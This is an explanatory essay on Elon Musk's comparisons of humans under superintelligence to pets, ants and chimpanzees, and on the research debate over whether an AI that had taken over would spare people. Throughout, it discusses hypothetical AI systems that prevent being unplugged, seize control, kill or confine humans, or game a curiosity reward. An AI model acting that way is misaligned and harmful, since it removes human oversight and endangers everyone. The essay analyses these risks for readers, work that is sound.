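# Would a superintelligence keep humans as pets? Elon Musk's Labrador and house-cat comparison

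## What Musk said, and who had said it before

In interviews in the mid-2010s, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, compared people living alongside superintelligent AI to pets, first Labradors and then house cats. People still quote both comparisons, usually as a warning and occasionally as a reassurance. They disagree about whether such an AI would have any reason to keep humans around, and whether life as a pet would be acceptable if it did.

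*Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that excels only at chess does not count. A *utility function* describes what a system is trying to bring about by ranking outcomes from worse to better. A chess program's might rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and it would include human feelings only if somebody added them. *Alignment* is the work of giving an AI system the goals that its makers, or people in general, would want it to have. An *AI takeover* is a situation in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer overrule them. Musk's comparison describes life after a takeover, since a Labrador cannot overrule its owner.

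### The StarTalk interview

Musk's Labrador comparison comes from StarTalk, the radio show and podcast of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in an episode that aired on 22 March 2015. Tyson had interviewed Musk at SpaceX's headquarters in Hawthorne, California. On the show he played the recording in pieces and discussed it with his co-host, the comedian Chuck Nice, and the engineer and television presenter Bill Nye.

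The interview was probably recorded some months before it was broadcast. StarTalk's page and transcript for the episode, *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, give no recording date, but Musk says "it's been 12 years" when discussing the progress of SpaceX, which he founded in 2002. He also mentions that he has already said publicly that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Digital Trends (2016) dates his tweet saying so to August 2014. This circumstantial evidence suggests that the interview was most likely recorded in the last months of 2014.

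Musk begins with his worry about recursive self-improvement. A program clever enough to rewrite itself produces a cleverer program, which is better at rewriting itself, and the process could run 24 hours a day on millions of computers. He says the improvement might be "non-logarithmic", presumably meaning that it would not slow down, since a logarithmic curve flattens as it rises. If that happened, he says, "that's all she wrote", and "we will be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky."

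Tyson picks up the word "pet", and Musk says that he has a Labrador and that it's the friendliest creature. Tyson then turns to domestication, suggesting that the machines would keep and breed the docile humans and get rid of the violent ones. Musk says "Yeah" and moves straight on to what he evidently regards as the real issue. He says that the utility function of a digital superintelligence, meaning what it is trying to optimize, is "of stupendous importance".

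His example is an AI with the seemingly safe goal of human happiness. Such an AI might decide to kill all the unhappy humans, because that would raise average happiness. Or it might conclude that dopamine and serotonin cause happiness, and so capture everybody and inject both chemicals directly into their brains. Both harms would come from the AI succeeding by a flawed measure that somebody gave it.

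The people in the injection case are alive, captive and, in a sense, looked after, but nobody would call them lucky. So when Musk spoke of luck in his Labrador comparison, he must have meant having a keeper whose goals happen to include something like a dog owner's concern for the dog, not just surviving in captivity.

Nye was not persuaded. He said somebody still has to shovel the coal that powers the computers, and asked why we couldn't just unplug the machine. Tyson replied that people like Musk expect a superintelligence to prevent you from unplugging it. Nye thought that sounded like "a solvable problem". They disagreed about whether a takeover could happen at all. If Nye is right, the pet comparison never applies, whether or not it accurately describes what would follow a takeover.

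### What the press got wrong

*Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*, a press report that a blog reposted, twice misquotes Musk's central sentence as "we won't be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky". Replacing "will" with "won't" reverses the meaning. Musk was saying that becoming a pet is the lucky outcome and the unlucky ones are worse, not that we would be lucky to avoid it.

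"Will" is the correct word. StarTalk's transcript is rough (it spells the animal "Pat Labrador"), but Motherboard, Vice's technology site, also quoted Musk as saying "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky". His next remark, about the friendliness of Labradors, fits that reading much better, and so does everything he later said about cats. Motherboard made a smaller mistake by presenting the line as Musk's reply when Tyson asked whether the machines would domesticate us. In the recording, Tyson brings up domestication afterwards.

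Tyson, the interviewer, proposed breeding people for docility, and Musk agreed. StarTalk's transcript does not name the speakers, but the press report attributes the line to Tyson. The transcript supports this, because the reply to that line begins with "Yeah" and continues into the speech about utility functions, which is certainly Musk's.

### House cats and anthills

Musk switched from the Labrador to the house cat on 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference, a technology industry event in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference* reports that he was on stage for more than an hour and discussed rockets, electric cars and AI. According to The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us*, he told the audience that on "any rate of advancement in AI, we will be left behind by a lot", and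 that people would be so far below the machines in intelligence as to be "a pet basically. Like a house cat". He called this the benign scenario.

The premise had become weaker, and so easier to accept. In the Tyson interview the trouble started with a machine improving itself at runaway speed. At the Code Conference any steady progress was enough, since a gap that keeps widening will eventually be as wide as the one between a person and a cat. Speed affects only the date. (It may affect more than that in practice, because slow progress leaves people time to react, but Musk did not go into this.)

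Business Insider's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI* quotes Musk as saying "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?", which led into his proposal for a brain implant. The same article paraphrases him as saying that people would be pets "even in the most banal situation", but The Journal quotes the word as "benign". The difference matters because "benign" means Musk was describing a case in which things go comparatively well, and an ordinary or likely case might be much worse.

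He repeated the image in 2017, in conversation with Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. In Urban's post on Musk's brain-implant company, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, Musk says that people will have to choose between being left behind, "effectively useless or like a pet", and finding some way to merge with AI. Urban reports that Musk added a second later, "A house cat's a good outcome, by the way." The remark makes plain what he had meant by luck. Judging by the same conversations, the worse outcomes he had in mind were a small group monopolizing AI power and an AI that "goes rogue".

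It is unclear whether Musk used either pet comparison again in 2018, but at some point he switched to ants. *Elon Musk Podcast*, Tony's post on a City University of New York blog, transcribes a later New York Times podcast in which he discussed the change with the journalist Kara Swisher. She recalled that Musk had first told her AI would treat us like house cats, and later, at his office, had compared us to an anthill instead. Only a jerk kicks over an anthill for no reason, but people building a highway roll over it without a thought. Musk agreed that this was his point: "A.I. does not need to hate us to destroy us." He added that it was "a risk not a prediction".

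Ants and cats are both far less intelligent than people, so the change of animal concerns the stronger party's attitude rather than the size of the gap. A cat's owner wants the cat to be there, while the road builder doesn't care whether the ants live or die, and that indifference is enough to kill them. The gap in intelligence explains why humans would not be the ones deciding, but not what would be decided.

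### Horses, dogs and Marvin Minsky

Musk's comparison goes back at least to a letter dated 13 June 1863 from the English author Samuel Butler to the editor of the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the letter, now known as *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler starts with the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley, which he treats as the primordial forms of mechanical life, and invites his readers to think seriously about the prospects of the human race.

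*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of mechanization and evolution in the nineteenth century, summarizes the rest of Butler's argument. Machines have developed far faster than animals or plants ever did. We keep giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and so "are ourselves creating our own successors". Free of feeling and emotion, the machines will become everything that the best and wisest person could aspire to be, and by then we will stand to the machine as "the horse and the dog" now stand to us. Butler wrote before there were computers, extrapolating from steam engines and Darwin's theory of evolution, which had been in print for less than four years.

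Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), this time including a dispute about it. The novel's opponent of machines argues that people must choose between "undergoing much present suffering" and being gradually superseded by their own creations. He says many people seem inclined to acquiesce in "so dishonourable a future" because humans would go on existing under the machines and would probably be better off. The dispute over whether comfort is worth the loss of rank had therefore appeared, in nearly its present form, within ten years of Butler's first version.

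Butler paired the dog with the horse, and in 1863 people kept horses mainly for work. Musk's Labrador and house cat do no work, so anyone who uses the modern version has to explain why a superintelligence would want company or anything else that people could supply.

The closest precedent for Musk's wording appeared in Life magazine on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach reported on a visit to the Stanford Research Institute, where a wheeled robot had just worked out that it could push a ramp against a platform, roll up it and shove a block off the top. Much of the article, however, is about what researchers expected next. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a leading figure in artificial intelligence, told Darrach that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. It would then educate itself and reach genius level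 in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers Darrach consulted thought this timetable wishful and predicted 15 years, but both forecasts were badly wrong.

The reasoning around the quotation has held up better than the forecast. People might give a computer ethical instructions to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but if it can write its own programs, it could presumably write one that overrides those instructions, even without malice. A computer that can design computers could design one more intelligent than itself, and so on, in a spiral that Minsky feared "could get out of control". Darrach asked the question that Nye would ask 45 years later: why not just unplug it? Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or its defences "is like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians,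 three years behind, would then have America at their mercy. This is a better answer than the one Nye got, because it holds even if the machine never fights back, as long as people have come to depend on it.

Once the computers got control, Minsky said, "we might never get it back. We would survive at their sufferance." He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Musk's argument in the StarTalk interview follows the same steps, from self-improvement to loss of control to becoming pets if we're lucky. The article appeared in a mass-market magazine before Musk was born. Nothing shows that he had read it, and a person who starts from the same premises could easily arrive at the same joke.

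Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, is also usually mentioned, but the quotation attributed to him needs some care. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* gives it as one sentence, in which Shannon foresees people becoming the dogs of robots and adds "I'm rooting for the machines". That version makes him sound as if he looked forward to the takeover.

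The quotation comes from an interview published in Omni magazine in August 1987. In the reprinted version, Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, its two halves answer separate questions. Shannon says "I am rooting for machines" when the interviewer asks if the growing strength of chess computers depresses him. The dogs come up some questions later, after he has agreed that he could imagine being friends with a robot. He says he sees no limit to what machines can do, and that "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". The reprint differs slightly from the magazine's text, so either Omni's editors or later quoters may have joined the two remarks. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a visit two years after the interview appeared, reports that he thought machines can think but doubted that they "would take over". His dog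 comparison was a cheerful remark about machines' abilities, and it should not be cited as support for Musk's scenario.

### Wozniak and Son

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the same comparison within days of the StarTalk broadcast, in a March 2015 interview with the Australian Financial Review. Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* reports that he wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on". He said he did not know, but he expected computers to take over and get rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently. The thought of ending up as a pet had made him resolve to treat his own dog "really nice".

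By June, Steve Wozniak had become more optimistic, though his prediction had barely changed in three months. Time's *Apple's Co-founder* (2015) reports that at a technology forum in Austin, Texas, he again predicted that machines would treat humans much as humans treat dogs, but hundreds of years from now. He now thought this would "turn out really good for humans", because machines that clever would see the need to preserve nature, including people.

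Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has made a similar comparison using fish. Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reported that he mocked people who resist AI by comparing them to goldfish at his company's annual conference in Tokyo in October 2023. That comparison did not apply to people who adopted the technology. When he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025, he extended it to everyone. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* quotes him as saying that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people, about the ratio he sees between a human brain and a goldfish's, and that "we will become fish".

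Son meant this to be reassuring. He told Lee that people try to make their pets happy and live in peace with them, and that a superintelligence would have no need to eat us because it "does not eat protein". Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now". His concern was reasonable, because Son's point rules out only one motive for harming humans. Musk worries that an AI could harm us while pursuing some other goal, as road builders kill ants without wanting to eat them. Son's company is also a major backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he was talking to a president who wants his country to be a power in AI.

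### Two claims in "if we're lucky"

Musk's phrase "if we're lucky" implies two claims. The first is that most of the ways a superintelligence could turn out are worse for humans than the life of a Labrador. The second is that humans can hope for nothing better than that life.

A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone who expects alignment to be hard but achievable can agree that a carelessly built superintelligence would probably be a disaster, and still hope for a future in which people stay in charge and have no master. That person accepts the claim about likelihood but rejects the claim about the best possible outcome. Wozniak in June 2015 and Son in Seoul come close to the opposite position, since they think we will probably become pets and would find that life rather pleasant.

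Musk never held without qualification that becoming a pet is the best outcome for humans. He told Tyson in the same interview that he was "quite optimistic about the future", and by 2017 he was describing the house cat as what awaits people who fail to merge with AI. Becoming a pet is the best outcome only if the superintelligence is a separate being and humans can no longer overrule it. Quoted without those conditions, the comparison sounds as if it applies to every future with advanced AI.

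He supported the claim about likelihood with an example but gave no estimate. The happiness machine shows that a goal that sounds kind can still lead to slaughtering people or putting drips in their skulls. It does not show how often that would happen, or how many possible goals would leave a place for people. Those answers depend on what use a superintelligence could have for us.

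## Whether humans would be useful or interesting enough to keep

A farmer who keeps a cat because it catches mice has an *instrumental reason* to keep it, meaning that the cat serves a further goal. A good enough mousetrap would remove that reason, but someone who is fond of the cat would still want to keep it. Wozniak and Musk have both argued that a superintelligence would let humans live. Most of their reasons look instrumental, though some depend on fondness.

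### Wozniak's reasons

In a hopeful talk in Austin in June 2015, Wozniak combined several reasons why machines would keep humans. *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (Griffin, 2015) quotes him as saying of the machines that "they'll know they have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature."

"Have to" could mean that the machines will depend on the living world, as people depend on it for air and food. That would be a weak instrumental reason, since a computer needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and a rainforest supplies none of them. Or it could mean that the machines will recognize a duty to preserve nature, in which case Wozniak is assuming that they already care about something beyond their own projects. Even then, humans might not benefit. Wardens sometimes shoot deer to preserve a forest, and a machine devoted to nature as a whole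 might well conclude that eight billion people are too many.

Nye had already given Tyson a better argument that a superintelligence would depend on humans, which is that somebody has to shovel the coal. Musk accepts a version of this. In a 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he pointed out that whales and dolphins are intelligent but have no hands, which limits what their intelligence can achieve, according to 钛媒体's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈*. He guessed that a purely digital superintelligence would raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30 percent. With robots and industry on the Moon, he thought output could reach a million times today's.

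If he is roughly right, an AI that can't do physical work has a strong reason to look after the people who can. That reason lasts until robots can do the work well enough, and Musk's own company is building humanoid robots as fast as it can. The AI's dependence on people may protect them during the transition, when it also gives them bargaining power, but it offers very little protection after a takeover, which is the situation the pet comparison describes.

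Wozniak's other reasons are about how the machines will feel towards us. "We're at least the gods originally," he said, and he joked that he now fed his dog steak and chicken every night on the principle of "do unto others". Gratitude can benefit whoever shows it, because others deal more readily with people known to return favours. But an AI that no human can overrule doesn't need a good reputation among humans. It might want one among other AIs, if there are any, but they would have to care how it treated us. Without that incentive, Wozniak's argument depends on the machine having a sense of gratitude or fair play, which somebody would have had to build in successfully.

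He also said that people "want to be the family pet" and to have somebody look after them. That may explain why people would let the machines take over, but it doesn't explain why the machines would look after them.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

Musk's later argument for human survival is more ambitious because it doesn't depend on the AI being fond of anyone. In a Fox News interview broadcast in April 2023, he told Tucker Carlson that he would build TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), an Associated Press report, paraphrases the safety case as the claim that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Understanding humanity is a narrower aim than understanding the universe, so the argument needs a reason why an AI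 with the broader aim would also have the narrower one.

He tried to supply it that July, when he launched his AI company, xAI, in an audio discussion on Twitter. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying, "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes a shorter version, "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars".

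Musk argues that an AI that wants to understand everything will want to keep humans because they are among the most interesting things there are. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that anyone curious about the universe would want to know where humanity will go. By then he no longer expected people to stay in charge. If there is a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, it is "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of it. That left the AI's curiosity as the main protection for people in his argument.

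### From house cats to chimpanzees

In July 2026 Musk made a new comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. In the published transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he answers that human control is unlikely because, with so large a gap in intelligence, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge".

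Musk sounded more relaxed about digital superintelligence than in 2023, when he said he would pause it if he could. He now thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he replied that the risk was "not zero". The transcript's publisher summarizes this as Musk maintaining the 10 to 20 percent estimate, but in that exchange the interviewer cited the figure and Musk did not repeat it.

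In the Economist interview, Musk used chimpanzees only to make a point about who gives the orders. He described how the chimpanzees would live when he talked with Isaacson for a podcast series called *The Builders*. Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026) announced the series a few days before it began on 20 October. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news item published on 2 December, dates the recording to 6 August. It reports the same interview and contains no new statement by Musk, though its headline promises an astonishing prophecy.

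Isaacson asked whether people would end up taking orders from machines. Musk said not necessarily, and that the AI probably wouldn't care about us. In 钛媒体's translation, he adds that humans do not manage the lives of chimpanzees in the jungle but let them live in their habitat. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a much freer Chinese version, puts the chimpanzees in a nature reserve, where people mark the boundary and leave them to breed. The other two Chinese accounts have jungle or forest, so the translator probably added the reserve.

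The reserve is an embellishment that changes the argument. People set land aside for a reserve because they have decided that the animals should survive, whereas chimpanzees in an ordinary forest survive because nobody has yet wanted the timber or farmland badly enough to clear the forest.

If a superintelligence treated people like wild chimpanzees rather than house cats, they would have more freedom but less protection. A cat's owner decides where it sleeps and whether it has kittens, but also feeds it, pays the vet and looks for it when it goes missing. A wild chimpanzee runs its own life, and most people would not notice if it died. This makes its position closer to that of the ants in the path of Musk's highway, which were fine until the road builders arrived, than to the cat's.

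Before he founded xAI, Musk used the same animals as a warning. He told *Axios on HBO* that once humans became more intelligent than the other primates, they confined them to "a very small habitat". According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, that some of them live in zoos, and that even their jungles are so narrowly bounded that they are "sort of like big cages". He called this "one possible outcome for us".

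The earlier description is more accurate. Chimpanzees are endangered because people hunt them for meat, clear their forests for farms, mines and timber, and pass on diseases to them. Hardly anybody who does these things has anything against chimpanzees. Biologists have warned about the decline for decades, so the people responsible have had the information. The species also has admirers who campaign for it, but its numbers keep falling. If the way humans treat chimpanzees is a guide to our future with AI, it suggests that a shrinking human population would live in whatever places the AI has no other use for.

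Two of Musk's claims in the Isaacson interview are also in tension. He said that the AI probably would not care about us, but also that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see what becomes of it. An AI that fostered us for that reason would care at least about what happens to us. If it were as indifferent to us as a person who never thinks about chimpanzees is to them, it would have to be curious about other things.

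### What curiosity would require

Suppose somebody manages to build a superintelligence with a strong and lasting curiosity. Humans are more interesting than rocks, but an AI that can rearrange matter doesn't have to choose between the two. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether humans are as interesting as every alternative, including whatever the AI could create in our place. Musk had told Patel that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that values variety can make its robots different from one another.

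Matter is plentiful, so an AI that wanted only a limited number of interesting things could build its fascinating new creatures out of Jupiter and keep the Earth as it is, as another interesting thing. An AI that wanted as much of interest as possible would use Jupiter and then the Earth too, unless what it found here was worth more to it than anything it could put in the same place.

A superintelligence that was curious about what humans are like could satisfy its curiosity with a very small fraction of us, and perhaps with good records and some frozen tissue. Researchers estimate what share of a population holds an opinion by asking a random sample. With *n* people the margin of error is about 1/√*n*, so 10,000 people give an answer to within about one percentage point, and it makes almost no difference whether the population is a million or eight billion. A sample of a million people,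 about one in every eight thousand now alive, would narrow the error to a tenth of a point.

Curiosity about what humans will do is more demanding. Musk makes this version of the argument when he talks about watching us spread to other planets. Interviewing a sample of people would not reveal their civilization's future, so the AI may need to observe billions of people who are free to surprise it. A simulation might not take fewer resources, because the only known way to find out what some complicated systems will do is to let them run, and human civilization already exists. This is the strongest point in the argument's favor, and it gives a curious AI some reason to keep a whole society rather than a few captive specimens.

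The AI still might not leave the society alone. Scientists who want to know how something works usually interfere with it, because watching one undisturbed case rarely shows what caused what. Curiosity about chimpanzees led Jane Goodall to observe them in the forest at Gombe, but it also led researchers to infect laboratory chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease. Being interesting and useful did little to protect those animals. An AI studying civilization might want to run a dozen small ones under different conditions, including famine and war.

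Shin makes the point with Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a computer that has killed the rest of humanity keeps five people alive and torments them. The story is fiction, but being interesting would not necessarily protect humans from such treatment, since plenty of human drama depends on people suffering.

A story Musk often cites raises a similar difficulty. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to deliver the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them. It kills them so that it can deliver their bodies without revealing the secret. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. Mowshowitz draws the more general lesson that a machine may do what you asked for instead of what you wanted. The instruction to "be curious about humanity" could fail in the same way. He points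 out that if an AI's aim is to know where humanity will go, it can answer that question most easily if humanity goes nowhere.

How long the AI's curiosity about humans would last depends on how its makers define curiosity. In *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers usually produce curiosity by adding a bonus for unfamiliar situations. In one common scheme the bonus is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the program has met that situation, so the bonus for the hundredth encounter is a tenth as large as for the first. Under a rule like this, humans would be worth watching only while they kept doing new things, and the AI could raise its reward by changing them or by moving on. Musk's engineers could invent a better definition, closer to the patient interest of a naturalist, but they would then have to specify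 which things the AI should find interesting and how gently it should study them, which is most of the alignment problem.

Musk seems to think that interest runs out. He told Isaacson that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs such simulations presumably cuts off the boring ones, so the important thing is not to become boring. He meant this as encouragement, but it also implies that a keeper motivated only by interest will switch us off once we become dull. A population that leaves all work and discovery to machines might become dull fairly quickly.

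Musk went beyond curiosity in the conversation with Patel. He said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilization, and imagined telling it, "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy." People are supposed to care about a parent whether or not the parent is interesting. The argument from curiosity is unnecessary if that instruction would work, and if it wouldn't, curiosity does not provide a reason to care about humans regardless of how interesting they are.

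### Horses and better substitutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to superintelligence stopped, consider whether an AI might keep some humans, as people kept some horses after cars and tractors took over most of the horses' work. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin by noting that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. They write that a similar decline in the human population would be the worst event in human history. Today it would mean the loss of more than six billion lives.

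Yudkowsky and Soares do not name a country, but the fall they describe matches the American record. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about three million by 1960. Some of that decline came from breeding fewer foals rather than from slaughter, which matters if the comparison is meant to predict how people would die as well as how many would remain. American horse numbers have since risen to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding. This supports their claim that a few of the surviving horses were still useful and the rest had owners who liked them.

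Economists may object that a superintelligence could still gain from trading with humans. By the principle of *comparative advantage*, two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or 100 songs, and a person can make one chip or ten songs. The AI gives up one chip for every song it makes. If the person writes ten songs for it, the AI can make ten more chips, so the person's hour is worth something to it.

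But the person also has to eat. If the land and energy that keep a human alive for that hour could run a machine that makes 50 chips, the AI gains more by taking the land than by buying the songs. Comparative advantage implies that trade is better than no trade, but not that trade is better than seizing what the other party lives on. In 1930 a horse could still pull a cart, but for many owners its work was no longer worth the cost of its hay.

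The comparison with horses overstates the AI's advantage in one respect, because horses never owned the farms and humans currently own everything. People who saw a takeover coming could refuse to give up their property, or set terms while the AI still needed human labor. After a takeover, that advantage would matter only if the AI chose to respect the terms.

Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine that people could have had artificial horses of much the same shape, but cheaper, easier and more fun to ride, and more affectionate. Real horses would then have lost most of their remaining place in sport and leisure. Early twentieth-century machines could replace horses for pulling but not for leisure riding. A superintelligence would not face such a limit for long, because it could keep inventing.

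A human might serve some purpose for an AI, such as working, conversing, or being interesting to watch. But evolution did not shape humans for that purpose, and a human body is only one way of arranging some 70 kilograms of matter and the energy that runs it. Some other arrangement would almost certainly serve the purpose better with the same resources, and an AI with advanced enough technology can find it and build it. A farmer who keeps a cat only to catch mice no longer has a reason to keep it once he has a better mousetrap. Similarly, an AI's instrumental reason to keep humans lasts only until it has something that serves the purpose better.

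It is uncertain how soon a superintelligence would stop finding humans useful. Human bodies repair themselves, run on plants, and already exist in large numbers, and it took over a century of engineering to replace horses to the extent we have. An AI might also find that replacing people takes more resources than it saves. These factors could delay replacement by years or decades, perhaps longer if AI progress in robotics and manufacturing is slow. But they give an AI that values humans only for their uses no reason to keep them permanently.

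The substitute argument fails when the reason for keeping someone is attachment to that particular individual. Yudkowsky and Soares say some horses survived because their owners cared about those horses in particular. Such an owner wouldn't accept a faster, friendlier and cheaper horse as a replacement, because it would be a different horse. Similarly, an AI that wanted these humans to go on living, and not merely something that did what humans do, would have no use for a better substitute.

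## Whether a small amount of care would be enough

If a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing humans, it wouldn't have to care about them very much to do so. Since 2023 a handful of AI safety researchers have argued, mainly in comment threads on the web forum LessWrong, about how little an AI that had taken over would give up and whether it would care enough to spare humans.

### An AI that doesn't care at all

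Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no preference about whether humans live or die would kill us without having to go out of its way. Living things contain energy, and the AI could achieve its goals a little faster by burning them. If it then enclosed the sun in solar collectors, a structure known as a *Dyson sphere*, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI never harmed anyone directly. Space holds far more energy than the Earth, but that wouldn't protect us, because the AI could take both.

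Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to get rid of the people than to guard against whatever they might build next.

The energy stored in living things gives an AI less reason to burn them than it might seem. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square meter of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that square meter. That is roughly right for land, but it means that burning every forest on Earth would yield, just once, the energy of about ten days' sunlight on the same land, far less than an AI could get by collecting sunlight over time.

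The post's argument covers only an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and Soares repeats this in the comments with growing exasperation. All he says about an AI that cares a tiny bit is that he thinks building one is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### The price of leaving humans alive

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, replied in the comments on Soares's post. He thought an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50 percent than to 99. He wanted Soares to put numbers on the argument, and he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually control.

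For the AI, the main drawback of sparing humans is delay. An AI that builds factories and power plants as fast as it can will wreck the climate, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by something like a month. Delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through the universe because cosmic expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. But that process takes billions of years, so a month's delay loses only a tiny share of the galaxies it could have reached.

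A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, including gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If sparing humans took that small a share of a superintelligence's resources, even a very weak preference for our survival would outweigh the gain from killing us, though a very weak preference for our absence would be just as decisive.

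He thought AIs were less likely to kill people out of complete indifference than for several other reasons. AIs at war with each other might be unable to spare even a few days. A fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or to carry out threats meant to make them back down. Or an AI might have specific plans for the Earth, such as covering it with a giant data center. Slight care offers little protection in these cases, because sparing people could mean giving up something the AI badly wants.

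Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, agreed with nearly all of this and added some instrumental reasons. An AI might keep people for trade or for science, or because it couldn't be sure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. It would eventually find better substitutes for people in trade and science, but weak reasons count for more when keeping people takes so few resources. Shulman answered the worry about a rival superintelligence by saying that several superintelligent guards for each human would use few resources compared with feeding that human, and that the guards could also help look after the humans.

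Aliens who cared about us might buy real humans from the AI, and substitutes would be no use to them. Soares concedes that an AI might scan people's brains and sell the scans to such aliens, perhaps for a zoo, though he regards this as death followed by an exotic afterlife.

Christiano mentions a stranger possibility, in which humans elsewhere in a very large universe kept control of their AIs. Those humans could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat their humans kindly. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation has a reason to be kind. Bargains like this, between parties who never communicate, are called *acausal trade*. Soares finds them implausible but doesn't rule them out. He doubts whether anyone out there would choose to spend resources on us when there are so many other things to want.

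### Bernard Arnault's $77

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky calculated how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth. MIRI, the institute he founded, republished the essay as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who say superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

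An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output. The Earth is a disc of radius *r* at a distance *d* from the sun, so it intercepts π*r*² out of a sphere of area 4π*d*², which is a fraction of (*r*/2*d*)², with *r* about 6.4 million meters and *d* about 150 billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky made the comparison, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

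Arnault could spend $77 on something if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. An AI that did want us alive wouldn't need a large solar system to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If all of that sunlight corresponds to Arnault's $77, the share we need corresponds to a small fraction of a cent.

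One objection is that rich people do give money away. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, and he presumably cares about some causes much less than that. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault may have done plenty of good, but argues that if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that he could spend it on. An AI with assorted small whims would therefore be very unlikely to spare us unless one of them was about us.

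This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the AI's wealth alone. It is less convincing against Christiano, because humans feature heavily in AI training. AI systems learn from what people have written, and people reward them for how they deal with people. If an AI picks up stray preferences in training, some may well concern humans, though we might not like how it acts on them.

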